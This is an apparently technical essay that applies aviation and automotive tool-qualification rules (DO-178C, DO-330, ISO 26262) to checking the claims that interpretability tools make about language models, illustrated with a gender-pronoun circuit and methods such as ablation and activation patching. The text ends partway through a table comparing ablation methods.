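# Checking the outputs of interpretability tools instead of qualifying the tools

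## Tool qualification, output checks and interpretability tools

In tool qualification, a developer of safety-related software shows that a software tool can be trusted for a stated use, so that nobody has to check its output every time. This is routine in the aircraft and car industries. Both industries also let a developer use an unqualified tool if its output is checked by other means each time the developer relies on it. This is output verification, and whatever does the checking, such as a person, a second tool or an experiment, is the checker.

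Interpretability tools are newer, and they produce claims about what happens inside a neural network, for instance that a few specific internal parts lead a language model to write "she" after "the nurse". The committees behind the aircraft and car standards did not have these tools in mind, so applying the standards to such claims is always an analogy. The analogy is attractive because researchers might be able to check a single output of an interpretability tool long before they could show that the tool is reliable in general.

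### How a tool error reaches the product

Engineers who write software for a flight computer or a brake controller depend on other programs, such as generators that turn diagrams into source code, compilers that turn source code into machine code, test benches, and programs that measure how much of the code the tests exercised. An error in one of these programs can introduce a fault into the product or leave an existing fault undetected.

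*ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs* (Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues) describes a test chain for car software in which one compiler builds both the product's code and the test program. If a compiler defect corrupts the product's code, the testers will very likely notice, since they compare the product's outputs with reference values. If the defect corrupts the test program, the test may go wrong and a fault in the product can go undetected.

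Most tool errors do not lead to faulty software in use. In *Dissimilar tools*, the certification consultant Frédéric Pothon (2015) points out that if a code generator crashes, it produces no software, if it writes malformed code, the compiler rejects it, and if it garbles a comment, the program behaves as before. The remaining case is that the generator writes code that departs from its input and no later step catches the departure. A tool error is therefore dangerous only when a check is missing, which is why checking the output can take the place of trusting the tool.

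### Aircraft software: DO-178C

DO-178C is the main guidance document for aircraft software. The US body RTCA issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. Regulators accept it as one route to approval, but not the only one. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) gives it that status in Europe, and the US aviation regulator has a parallel circular. DO-178C consists largely of objectives, such as "source code conforms to standards", and the developer has to produce evidence for each. Credit is what an assessor lets the developer claim, or leave undone, based on a tool's output.

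DO-178C defines tool qualification as "the process necessary to obtain certification credit for a software tool", and the qualification holds only within one specific airborne system. Under Section 12.2, a tool needs qualification when its use eliminates, reduces or automates a DO-178C process "without its output being verified".

So the need has two parts: the tool takes over required work, and nobody verifies the result. Take either away and the need disappears. The consequences appear in Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, which has no official force:

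- A tool that plays no part in showing compliance with an objective needs no qualification.
- A tool that could insert an error needs none if the developer verifies its outputs independently of the tool.
- A tool that could only miss an error needs none if the developer independently verifies its output, "including confirmation of the activity" that the tool replaced, reduced or automated.

The extra clause in the last item matters a good deal for interpretability. If a tool searches for faults and reports none, the clause, read plainly, requires somebody to confirm the search itself as well as check that the report is complete and well formed.

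The compiler is a familiar example of the exemption. Few tools influence the final product more, yet the Forum notes that typical aerospace projects leave the source code compiler unqualified, because testing the finished application verifies the compiler's output.

If nobody verifies a tool's output, how strictly the tool must be qualified depends on the software level and the tool criterion. The software level runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effect would be minor. The tool criterion describes the harm that the tool could do. Together they determine which of five tool qualification levels applies, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The table combines Pothon's account of the criteria with the levels that EASA lists.

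| Tool criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the developer uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error, and criterion 2 does not apply | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

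A code generator whose output nobody reviews falls under criterion 1. A source code analyser can fall under criterion 2 or 3, depending on how the developer uses its results. Criterion 3 applies if the developer claims only that the code obeys the coding standard the analyser checks, but criterion 2 applies if the developer uses the results to justify skipping certain tests. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains the difference by the principle that aircraft software should pass through several filters, each of which may catch errors the others missed. Skipping tests removes a filter, so the analyser has to be good enough to justify removing it.

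Some levels take much more work than others. The Forum counts 76 objectives for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5, the level that applies to most tools. At TQL-5 the developer treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence about how its makers built it. At TQL-4 the developer also needs requirements that describe everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool meets those requirements.

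These objectives are in a companion document, DO-330. It is also meant for use in other industries, provided each industry first defines its own criteria and its own rule for choosing a qualification level. Anyone who wanted to qualify an interpretability tool under DO-330 would have to start by defining both, because the aviation criteria are written for airborne software and don't cover trained networks.

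*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that, in both aviation and cars, a tool's qualification covers only a specific application and is the responsibility of the tool's user. Verifying the tool's output instead gains the developer less than qualifying the tool. If a developer verifies the output of an unqualified code generator, Pothon allows credit for some of the objectives on the code itself but no reduction in testing, whereas a qualified generator may justify a reduction.

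### Car software: ISO 26262

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has an exemption similar to aviation's, but within a more graded scheme. According to Conrad, Sandmann and Munier (2011), in *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262*, the clause in part 8 on confidence in software tools applies when activities that the standard requires rely on the tool working correctly and the tool's relevant outputs "are not fully examined or verified". A tool whose relevant outputs are fully verified is therefore outside the clause from the start.

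For the tools that remain, the developer makes two judgements. Tool impact (TI) concerns the harm an error could do. A tool gets TI1 if there is no possibility that its errors insert a fault into the product or hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) concerns the chance that something in the development process prevents or catches the error. Siemens, in a guide to the 2018 edition, gives TD1 as high confidence, TD2 as medium confidence and TD3 as everything else. The two ratings combine into a tool confidence level (TCL), which Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* lays out as follows:

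| Tool impact | Tool error detection | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | any | TCL1 | not required |
| TI2 | TD1 (high confidence) | TCL1 | not required |
| TI2 | TD2 (medium confidence) | TCL2 | required |
| TI2 | TD3 (anything less) | TCL3 | required |

People who move between industries can easily misread the numbering, because TQL-1 is the most demanding qualification level in aviation, while TCL1 in the automotive industry means that a tool needs no qualification.

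Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* says that most tools rate TI2, since nearly any tool could introduce an error or overlook one. The practical question is then whether a developer can argue for TD1. That argument has to begin with a list of potential errors, by which Slotosch and colleagues mean everything that could go wrong with a tool of that type, such as losing data on the way to an output file, rather than the known bugs of a product. The developer then sets a countermeasure for each potential error. This can be a check that detects the error after it has happened, for example by inspecting the output, or a restriction that prevents it, for example by limiting the inputs or the functions that engineers may use.

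They applied the method to a working chain of 37 tools for car software, with 136 distinct uses. In the original process, 11 tools stood at TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification. The team then added checks, most of which took little effort, such as having a person read a log of the compiler calls. Ten tools moved to TCL1 and one stayed at TCL2. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. The result is encouraging for output checks, but most of the paper's authors work for Validas, a company that develops software for this kind of analysis. The detection ratings also came from review by the engineers who used the tools, and nobody tested the checks by planting errors and counting how many they caught.

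Slotosch and colleagues contrast ISO 26262 with DO-178C, where, as they read it, a tool's classification does not depend on whether other steps would detect its errors. That is right about the qualification level but could mislead about the exemption from qualification. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), one subsection of DO-178C covers whether a tool needs qualification and the next covers the level, and verification of the tool's output counts only in the first. In aviation, a check therefore either removes the need for qualification or leaves the level unchanged, while under ISO 26262 a moderately reliable check still lowers the rating. This difference matters for interpretability, a young field whose checks are mostly only moderately reliable.

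### What an interpretability tool looks at

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied how such models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-2, come to prefer one pronoun over another. In their example, the model given "The nurse said that" assigned "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" reversed the preference, raising "he" to about 31.5% and lowering "she" to about 2.4%. The ratio of "he" to "she" rose from roughly 0.14 to roughly 13.

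Anyone can observe this from outside, but it is harder to find out what happens inside the network between the word "nurse" and the word "she". The network processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. The activation depends on the input, so "nurse" and "man" produce different ones. A single entry in the list is the activation of one neuron. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, so what the network computed at "nurse" can affect its prediction three words later.

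Developers design the training process, but the network learns its own way of doing the task, so no engineer wrote these numbers or decided what they should stand for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, compares working out how the network does the task to reverse engineering an unfamiliar machine, which involves taking it apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. Three kinds of tool will come up repeatedly, and each is used to make a different kind of claim.

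A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the model's activations. For example, a probe could predict from the activation at the occupation word whether people stereotype that occupation as female. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains that information, but the model may not use it. Vig and colleagues stress that a representation may hold information by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the probe learned from what the model had learned.

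A **sparse autoencoder feature** is a unit meant to be easier to describe than a single neuron, which tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it becomes active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, has an example similar to the nurse sentence. When asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model gave a list that alternated between "she" and "he". The researchers then forced a feature they had labelled "gender bias awareness" to five times its usual maximum, and the model replied that the sentence typically continues with a feminine pronoun, adding a remark on the history of nursing and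 on stereotypes.

A **circuit** is a set of components, and the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a particular task. Pronouns have become a common test for circuits too. *APP* (2025), which presents a faster method for finding circuits, uses the sentence "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't", where the expected next word is "she". The contrasting sentence, "That person is such a good friend, isn't", removes the gendered name. The score is the model's raw output for "she" minus its raw output for "he". The word "So" gives both sentences the same number of tokens, the units in which the model reads text, so that each position in one matches a position in the other. *Beyond Patching* (2026) contrasts a stereotyped occupation with an explicit "man" or "woman", which is closer to the original nurse example.

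### Changing the inside of a model

Researchers can also intervene on a network, which means deliberately changing an activation while the network runs. Artificially increasing the "gender bias awareness" feature was an intervention of the kind called steering. Two other kinds matter more for checking claims.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with a stand-in value. The stand-in may be zero, the component's average activation over many texts, or its activation on another text chosen at random. Suppose a tool has identified a group of attention heads as the pronoun circuit. A researcher can ablate those heads and see whether the preference for "she" disappears, or instead ablate every head outside the group. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) used the second approach on a different grammatical task, ablating every head outside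 the candidate circuit and comparing the remaining circuit's average score with the full model's.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. In the nurse example, a researcher first runs the model on "The man said that" and stores the activation of one neuron. The researcher then runs the model on "The nurse said that" and replaces that neuron's activation with the stored value. If "he" becomes more likely relative to "she", some of the effect of the noun passes through that neuron. Vig and colleagues made substitutions of this kind for neurons and attention heads and found much of the gender effect in a relatively small part of the network.

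They took their method from causal inference, the study of how an outcome changes after an intervention, and they point out that it is easier to apply to a network than to a patient. A doctor cannot give one patient both drug A and drug B in the same circumstances, but a researcher can run the same sentence through a network with and without the change as often as needed.

However, patching can be used to find circuits as well as to check them. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), the researchers found a circuit by patching components one after another, using three ways of corrupting the prompt, and keeping those whose replacement made the model worse at predicting three-letter acronyms. If someone else checked that circuit with a patching experiment, the check would rely on the same main technique as the tool that found it.

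### The assessor's question

Suppose a developer has to convince an outside assessor that a language model does not choose pronouns based on occupation. The developer reports that an interpretability tool found four attention heads that carry the stereotype from the occupation to the pronoun, and that those heads have been disabled. If the claim is wrong, the developer has disabled the wrong heads and left the stereotype in place. Because the tool's output directly changed the product, the nearest aviation analogue is a criterion 1 tool.

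Another developer writes: "Our tool searched the model and found no such mechanism." If the tool is wrong, it has failed to reveal a fault. If the developer wants credit only for the search, the case resembles criterion 3. If the developer has also cancelled a round of tests on the model's actual answers because the search made them look unnecessary, it resembles criterion 2. Under the car industry's scheme, both developers' tools would rate TI2, since an error in either could leave a fault in the model. The confidence required in each tool would then depend only on how likely its errors are to be detected.

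Neither tool has been qualified, so the assessor cannot accept the claims on the tool's reputation and asks each developer how the output was checked. The developer whose tool found the four heads can at least offer an experiment on them as evidence. The other developer's tool found nothing, which leaves no component to ablate or patch, so that developer must show in some other way that the tool would have found the mechanism if it had been there.

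## What a check must show before qualification can be skipped

DO-178C lets a developer leave a tool unqualified if somebody verifies its output, but "verified" could mean anything from glancing at a log file to redoing the whole job. The fullest explanation is in FAQ D.7 of DO-330, the companion document on tools, which covers how a developer might use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Pothon quotes the FAQ's answer and applies it to several kinds of tool.

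### The demands of FAQ D.7

A check has to satisfy every DO-178C objective that applies to the tool's output. For source code there are six. The code must comply with the software architecture and with the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. It must also follow the coding standard, trace back to the requirements, be verifiable, and be accurate and consistent. The developer may combine human review, analysis and other tools to meet these objectives, but must first work out which of them a tool can address.

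The objective on accuracy shows why that step matters. It covers the longest time the code could take to run, how much memory it uses and whether its arithmetic can overflow. DO-178C accepts that reviewing the code may not be enough to establish these properties and that the developer may have to run further tests. A checker that compared the code perfectly with its design would still leave this objective partly unmet.

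If the checker is itself a tool and nobody verifies its output, it needs qualification instead of the tool it checks. This can still save a great deal of work, because a tool that only checks usually needs a much lower qualification level than a tool that builds.

FAQ D.7 also requires the developer to avoid common causes, meaning anything that could make the tool and its checker wrong together. It gives two ways to do this and allows others. The first is independent development, in which separate people follow a separate development process, though they may work for the same company. Showing this independence can take more records than qualification normally would. The second is a dissimilar technical approach, which the FAQ compares to solving an equation by one mathematical process and checking the answer by another.

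On Pothon's strict reading, two tools that use the same library are not dissimilar, and two tools written in the same language may not be either, since they depend on the same compiler or interpreter. He adds that neither tool must be able to alter the other's output, which needs attention when both run on one workstation. Slotosch and colleagues show how a common cause can be hidden with an example from the car industry, where compilers from different suppliers may contain the same commercial parser, the part that reads source code. Interpretability researchers mostly write in Python and rely on a handful of shared libraries, so very few pairs of their tools would pass on Pothon's reading.

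### Two code generators and a comparer

In Pothon's main example, an unqualified code generator (the production generator) turns a design model into the source code for the aircraft. A separate team develops a reference generator, which writes a second version of the code from the same design model. This second version is never used on the aircraft. A comparer then reports any difference between the two versions.

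The production generator would need TQL-1 for level A software if nobody verified its output. In this arrangement it needs no qualification. The reference generator and the comparer, which the developer qualifies together as a single tool, need only TQL-5 because they can miss an error in the flight code but cannot introduce one. But if the developer uses the comparison to justify dropping some other process, the pair falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4 at levels A and B.

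Much of Pothon's analysis explains why this often saves less work than it seems to. Two versions of the code can agree and both be wrong about the requirements, so agreement alone satisfies none of the six objectives. The developer has to write operational requirements for the pair, stating what it must do in use. A generator might be required to write an exact sequence of code for a given element of the design, whereas the pair must be required to report an error if the code for that element is anything other than that sequence. The developer needs such a requirement for every element that the design language permits, plus others for the coding standard and the architecture, and then has to test them in every permitted combination.

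Pothon concludes that this document may be harder to write than the one for the generator. The approach has worked for simple output such as configuration files and databases, where somebody can specify the exact contents in advance. For code that implements a functional design, developers usually need several tools and human review.

Pothon has particular trouble with code that should not be there. An undocumented function doesn't violate any single translation rule, and he can suggest little more than a general requirement to detect such code, backed by accurate requirements elsewhere and many tests. Claims about neural networks raise the same problem.

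In a variant of the example, the reference generator writes its version in a language that is easier to read. People verify the readable version, and a tool then shows that it is equivalent to the real one. Pothon points out that the developer must show that verifying the readable version catches the same errors as verifying the real one. That requires the two versions to be very similar, in which case reading the real one would take about as much effort. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they study a simplified stand-in for a network and argue that the findings hold for the network itself. They also need to prove equivalence, but the point about effort has less force because nobody can simply read a neural network.

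He also explains why checking a tool's output earns less credit than qualifying the tool. To qualify a code generator, a developer runs a representative set of input files through it, verifies the results and measures how well the tests cover its requirements. This completes part of the testing that each new piece of generated code would otherwise need, so the developer may claim credit for it later. A developer who only checks each output does none of this testing in advance. Similarly, verifying an interpretability tool's claim about one model gives an assessor a reason to accept that claim, but little reason to accept the tool's next one.

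### Two analysers instead of one

Most interpretability tools report on a model rather than build anything, so Pothon's two short chapters on verification tools are more relevant to them. At software levels A and B, a single criterion 2 tool needs TQL-4. Pothon proposes that two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 could take its place, which would help because a commercial supplier may not provide the development evidence that TQL-4 requires.

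Criterion 3 offers no such gain. A single tool already needs only TQL-5, and an unqualified tool earns no credit if nobody verifies its output. Adding more unqualified tools doesn't help, which he writes as "n x 0 = 0".

| Tool criterion | Software level | One tool | Two dissimilar tools, as Pothon proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to D | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | production generator unqualified; reference generator with comparer at TQL-5 |
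| 2 | A and B | TQL-4 | both at TQL-5 |
| 2 | C and D | TQL-5 | at least one at TQL-5 |
| 3 | A to D | TQL-5 | at least one at TQL-5 |

The zero in that formula refers to credit, and he agrees that a second unqualified tool may well help find errors. He also notes that, as an exception, two unqualified tools have sometimes been accepted in practice for very simple jobs, such as comparing a file of new test results with a file of old ones. Such programs are so widely used that qualifying one would probably reveal nothing new about it.

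Pothon rejects the comparison between paired development tools and redundant aircraft components, though readers who know how aircraft use redundancy may find the formula harsh. Designers can sometimes meet the most demanding level for an aircraft system with two independent components, each developed one level lower. Both components are installed in the aircraft, whereas two development tools contribute to a single piece of software, so a fault that both tools miss remains in the software that flies.

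Two tools must also verify the same thing on the same material for one to check the other. If two analysers look for different faults, they complement each other, but both remain unchecked. This is easy to overlook in interpretability. For example, a probe can show that an activation contains information about gender stereotypes, and a circuit tool can show that certain attention heads affect the pronoun. These findings fit together, but they are about different things, so either could be wrong while the other is right.

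### An unsettled question in the industry

Subsection 11.5 of DO-330 lists dissimilar tools as an example of an "alternative method" for tool qualification. Pothon thinks this is a mistake. An alternative method is another way of meeting the DO-330 objectives after the developer has determined the qualification level. A second tool matters before that point, because it affects whether the first tool needs qualification and at what level.

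He reports that the topic was controversial in the Forum for Aeronautical Software, whose members could not agree on a paper and dropped the proposal as outside their scope. He then published his analysis as a personal view. The group returned to the subject in its *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017), which takes the same position in nearly the same words, that dissimilar tools are not an alternative to qualification but modify the need for it and the level that applies. The paper does not state which levels apply.

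The levels in the right-hand column of the table are one experienced consultant's proposals. Pothon expects developers to negotiate each case with the certification authority, starting early, and he rates the benefits of dissimilar tools as generally very low. A developer who shows an assessor two interpretability tools that agree can't cite a settled rule on how much their agreement should count, even from the industry that has considered the question longest.

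### Which criterion fits an interpretability tool

The criterion depends on how the developer uses the output, so the same interpretability tool can fall under any of the three. Suppose researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find a feature, which they label "gender stereotype".

If a developer only reports how often the feature activates on a set of test sentences, the tool stays under criterion 3. If the developer uses a low rate to cancel tests of the model's answers or a planned round of retraining, the tool moves to criterion 2, which covers development work as well as verification. If the developer ships a version of the model that holds the feature at zero, the tool falls under criterion 1.

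A project can move from criterion 3 to criterion 2 without anyone deciding to make the change. For example, a team commissions an interpretability report for information, and as the deadline approaches, somebody cites it as a reason to shorten the test plan. This changes the credit claimed for the tool, even though the tool and the report are the same. An assessor should therefore have the developer write down the intended credit before anyone runs the tool.

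Criterion 1 is the most demanding category, yet it may have the easiest check. A developer can test the edited model's answers directly, just as tests of the finished application check an unqualified compiler. If the edited model passes every test that an unedited model would have to pass, nobody needs to accept the explanation of the feature. But those tests are not enough if the developer claims more than they show. For instance, the developer might claim that because the edit removed the cause of stereotyping, the model will not stereotype untested occupations either. That claim depends on the feature being what its label suggests, so it needs a separate check.

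### When a tool finds nothing

If a tool reports that it found no stereotype mechanism, a researcher has nothing to ablate or patch to check the result. The model may have no such mechanism, or the tool may have failed. The report would be the same in both cases, so studying it can't show whether the tool worked.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software requires a check to confirm the activity that the tool replaced. If that activity was a search, the check must either carry out a second search or show that the original would have succeeded if there had been something to find.

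Slotosch and colleagues discuss a close parallel from car software. A coverage tool measures which parts of the code the tests exercised. If it wrongly reports full coverage, nobody notices the untested code or the faults in it. Their countermeasure is to measure coverage again with a different tool at a different stage of testing. They warn that the acceptance criteria must be equally strong at both stages, and that the developer has to check whether both stages use the same test design methods and equivalent goals.

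A second search of a neural network would have to cover at least the same layers, range of texts and kinds of mechanism as the first. A search limited to attention heads cannot show that no neuron carries the stereotype.

If the second search also finds nothing, its report raises the same doubt as the original. If neither tool has been shown to work, Pothon's formula applies and the credit is still zero. The developer can resolve this by showing that at least one of the tools finds such mechanisms when they exist, for example with known-answer tests on models with a planted mechanism. But that is much of the work of qualifying the tool, so the exemption saves much less for null results than it appears to.

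A developer could check the null result more simply by asking the model to write about many occupations and looking at its pronouns. A stereotyped answer would refute the null result. If no such answer appears, the evidence comes from these behavioural tests, and the search adds evidence only about inputs the tests did not reach. A developer who used the search to justify cancelling the tests can no longer use this check.

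Claims that do name components contain null results too. "These four heads carry the stereotype" usually implies that no other part of the network does, and a developer who disables the four heads is relying on that implication. Ablating them tests whether they matter but doesn't rule out a fifth head that does the same job on other sentences. Pothon's undocumented function is the same problem in source code, because checking everything on a list doesn't show that the list is complete.

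### Five conditions for a check

Neither industry's standard lists the tests that a check on an interpretability tool must pass, but we can take most of them from those industries' rules, with one addition.

| Condition | A check counts only if | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | it addresses every part of the claim for which the developer wants credit | DO-330, FAQ D.7: every objective that applies to the output |
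| Discrimination | it would have failed if the claim were false | ISO 26262: the rating for tool error detection |
| Representative states | it examines the model in internal states that the model reaches in ordinary use | neither standard |
| Independence | no shared assumption, dataset, component or team could make the tool and the checker wrong together | DO-330, FAQ D.7: avoidance of common causes |
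| Trusted checker | separate evidence shows that the checker works | DO-330, FAQ D.7: qualification of an automated checker |

**Coverage** is harder to judge for a network than for source code, because nobody has written the equivalent of the six objectives for networks. The developer has to break the claim into parts. The claim about the four heads has at least four parts: that the heads affect the pronoun, that they carry the stereotype rather than other information about the noun, that nothing else carries it, and that all this holds for every occupation and sentence type in scope. An experiment on twenty sentences about nurses covers the first part, and only for nurses. The assessor and the developer should agree on the parts before the check begins, because afterwards it is tempting to define the claim as whatever the experiment tested.

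**Discrimination** comes from the car industry's practice of pairing each potential error with a check that would catch it. Slotosch and colleagues' software rejects a pairing if no data passes from the step where the error occurs to the step where the check takes place, because the check could not detect the error. An experiment on a network can fail less obviously. If ablating any four heads would remove the preference for "she", then ablating the four heads in the claim can't support it, because the experiment would give the same result if the claim were false.

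The 37-tool study relied on engineers' judgement of a check's discrimination, but a researcher working on a network can measure it by making up false claims and counting how many the check rejects.

The **representative states** requirement has no counterpart in the standards because their checks, such as reviewing source code, do not change the product. But an intervention may put the network into a combination of activations that no ordinary text would produce. The experiment then shows how the network behaves in that state, which may differ from how it behaves in use.

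The rule in ISO 26262 that comes closest to covering interventions is a clause on tool validation, which a reader quotes in a comment below a Semiconductor Engineering article. It requires the developer to examine how a tool reacts to anomalous operating conditions, such as incomplete input data. Interventions are different because the checker disturbs the product, not the tool.

**Independence** must be broader for interpretability tools than FAQ D.7 describes. The FAQ was written for tools that people program, so it focuses on separate teams and different techniques. But sparse autoencoders and probes learn from data, so two separate teams can train probes on the same flawed set of example sentences, and both probes will have the same flaw. The checker can also rely on the same assumption as the tool, for example that the model stores each concept as a single direction in its activations.

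In aviation, the tools used to test a checker usually don't need qualification themselves, which prevents an endless regress. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), tools used to qualify another tool must be qualified if that other tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies their output. They need no qualification if the other tool is at TQL-5, as a checker usually is.

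When a tool does need qualification, the car industry has four ways to qualify it. The Semiconductor Engineering article, which takes the view of the toolmaker Synopsys, lists them as documented earlier use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development under a safety standard. Earlier use counts only if the purpose was the same, the specification has not changed and somebody kept systematic records of malfunctions. Few research tools have such a history, and no safety standard covers their development. That leaves validation for most interpretability checkers, which the article also recommends for most chip-design tools.

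Evidence that a tool is reliable can also go out of date. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors by mathematical means, warns that under DO-330 a research tool may need to be qualified again after each release that changes what it can do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which borrows DO-330's rules for the governance of AI, notes that an earlier qualification carries over only if the tool's version, operating environment and operational requirements, among other things, stay the same, and that the applicant must prove this. A language model under development may change every few weeks. By analogy, showing that a checker is reliable on one version of the model does not show that it is reliable on the next.

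### What standards for machine learning add

Both industries are writing standards for products that contain machine learning, but so far these standards have not settled how to treat interpretability tools.

In aviation, the standard to watch is ED-324, which the US body SAE International will publish as ARP6983. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with publication targeted for 31 December 2026. In August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to the committee's presentation, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which also mentions about 1,800 comments from an earlier ballot. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance and says it builds heavily on DO-178C.

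According to the presentation, people cannot directly understand the design of a machine-learning model, and nobody can trace its low-level design to the functions it is meant to perform. An interpretability tool might one day earn credit by providing that trace. The draft instead relies mainly on measured performance, together with controls on data and process. The text of the presentation does not mention tool qualification.

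The first issue of the draft also covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to software level C. Reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train chat models, is left to a second issue. If DO-178C's table of levels continues to apply, criteria 2 and 3 both lead to TQL-5 at level C, so a developer who used an interpretability tool's report to drop tests would not have to qualify the tool to a higher level than one who merely filed the report. The one real advantage that Pothon found for dissimilar tools also does not apply, since it exists only at levels A and B.

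European regulation is also unfinished. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026, but has not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The car industry is further along. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024 and already marks it for revision. The contents list of the August 2024 draft includes a clause on confidence in tools, with separate parts for the frameworks developers use to build AI models and for the tools that support the safety work. According to Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, the principles of ISO 26262's clause on tool confidence apply directly. On that reading, an interpretability tool used on a car's neural network would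 receive ISO 26262's ratings for tool impact and error detection, and a good enough check could still make qualification unnecessary.

According to ISO's summary, however, the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI methods, as many interpretability tools do. A script that patches activations is ordinary software, so the usual approach of listing its potential errors should work. Probes and sparse autoencoders are trained, so besides having ordinary bugs they can learn the wrong thing from their training data. The developer has to work out how to list and catch those errors without specific guidance.

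## Checking a claim by ablation and activation patching

When a tool reports that four attention heads carry a gender stereotype, the most direct check is to change those heads while the model runs and see whether the pronouns it outputs change. Two careful researchers can test the same claim in different ways and reach opposite conclusions. Whoever runs the check therefore has to make several choices before the first run, and the assessor should see them in writing.

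### From a claim to a test

To test the claim that "these four heads carry the stereotype", we need to restate it as a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, we could predict that if we replace the heads' activations with ones that hold no information about the occupation, the model's preference for "she" after "nurse" and 99 similar words will fall by at least half, and its choice between "is" and "are" will stay the same. We include "is" and "are" because an intervention that simply damages the model would also weaken the preference for "she".

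The checker next chooses the intervention: which components to change, at which positions in the text, and what to put in their place. The checker also chooses a metric, often the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score, or logit, for "she" minus its logit for "he". A difference of zero means the two words are equally likely, and 3.0 means "she" is about 20 times as likely as "he".

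The pass mark has to be set before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a developer who hoped for 80% and got 55% can set the pass mark at 50%.

Finally, the checker repeats the experiment on random components. Suppose the experiment reduces the preference for "she" by 60% on the four heads, and by 55% on a typical set among 200 random sets of four heads from the same layers. The 60% is then little evidence that the four heads are special. But false claims about random sets are easy to reject, because most heads may do little on any one task. A harder control uses heads that matter for the sentence but not for gender, such as heads that locate its subject.

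*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns part of this procedure into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. The third test is needed because the whole network would pass the first perfectly. The tests gave mixed results on six published circuits. For two circuits, the paper reports that removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. A claim that every listed part matters would have been wrong for those two, even if the circuit as a whole reproduced the model's behaviour.

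### What to put in a component's place

Ablation replaces a component's output with a stand-in value, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) shows that the result depends heavily on which value is used. The replacement can harm the model's performance in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the sentence as a different one or receives a combination of signals that no training text produced. Someone checking whether a component matters wants to measure the effect of deletion, but the experiment measures both effects together.

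Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with whichever constant does the least harm. If M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, and M(x, a) is its output when the component is fixed at the value a, the stand-in is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where L measures how far the two outputs differ. The constant cannot carry information about the particular input, so deletion is complete. Any extra damage under another method that also removes all information about the input must then come from spoofing. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson find an approximate value by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks.

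They compared the methods on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". The right-hand column shows the damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under each method, for the median component of GPT-2 small.

| Method | Stand-in value | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage |
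|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | 11.1% |
| Resampling ablation | the component's activation on another input drawn at random | 17.7% |
| Mean ablation | the component's average activation over the task's inputs | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual ablation | its activation on a matched input without the relevant information | 88.9% |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that does the least harm | 100% |

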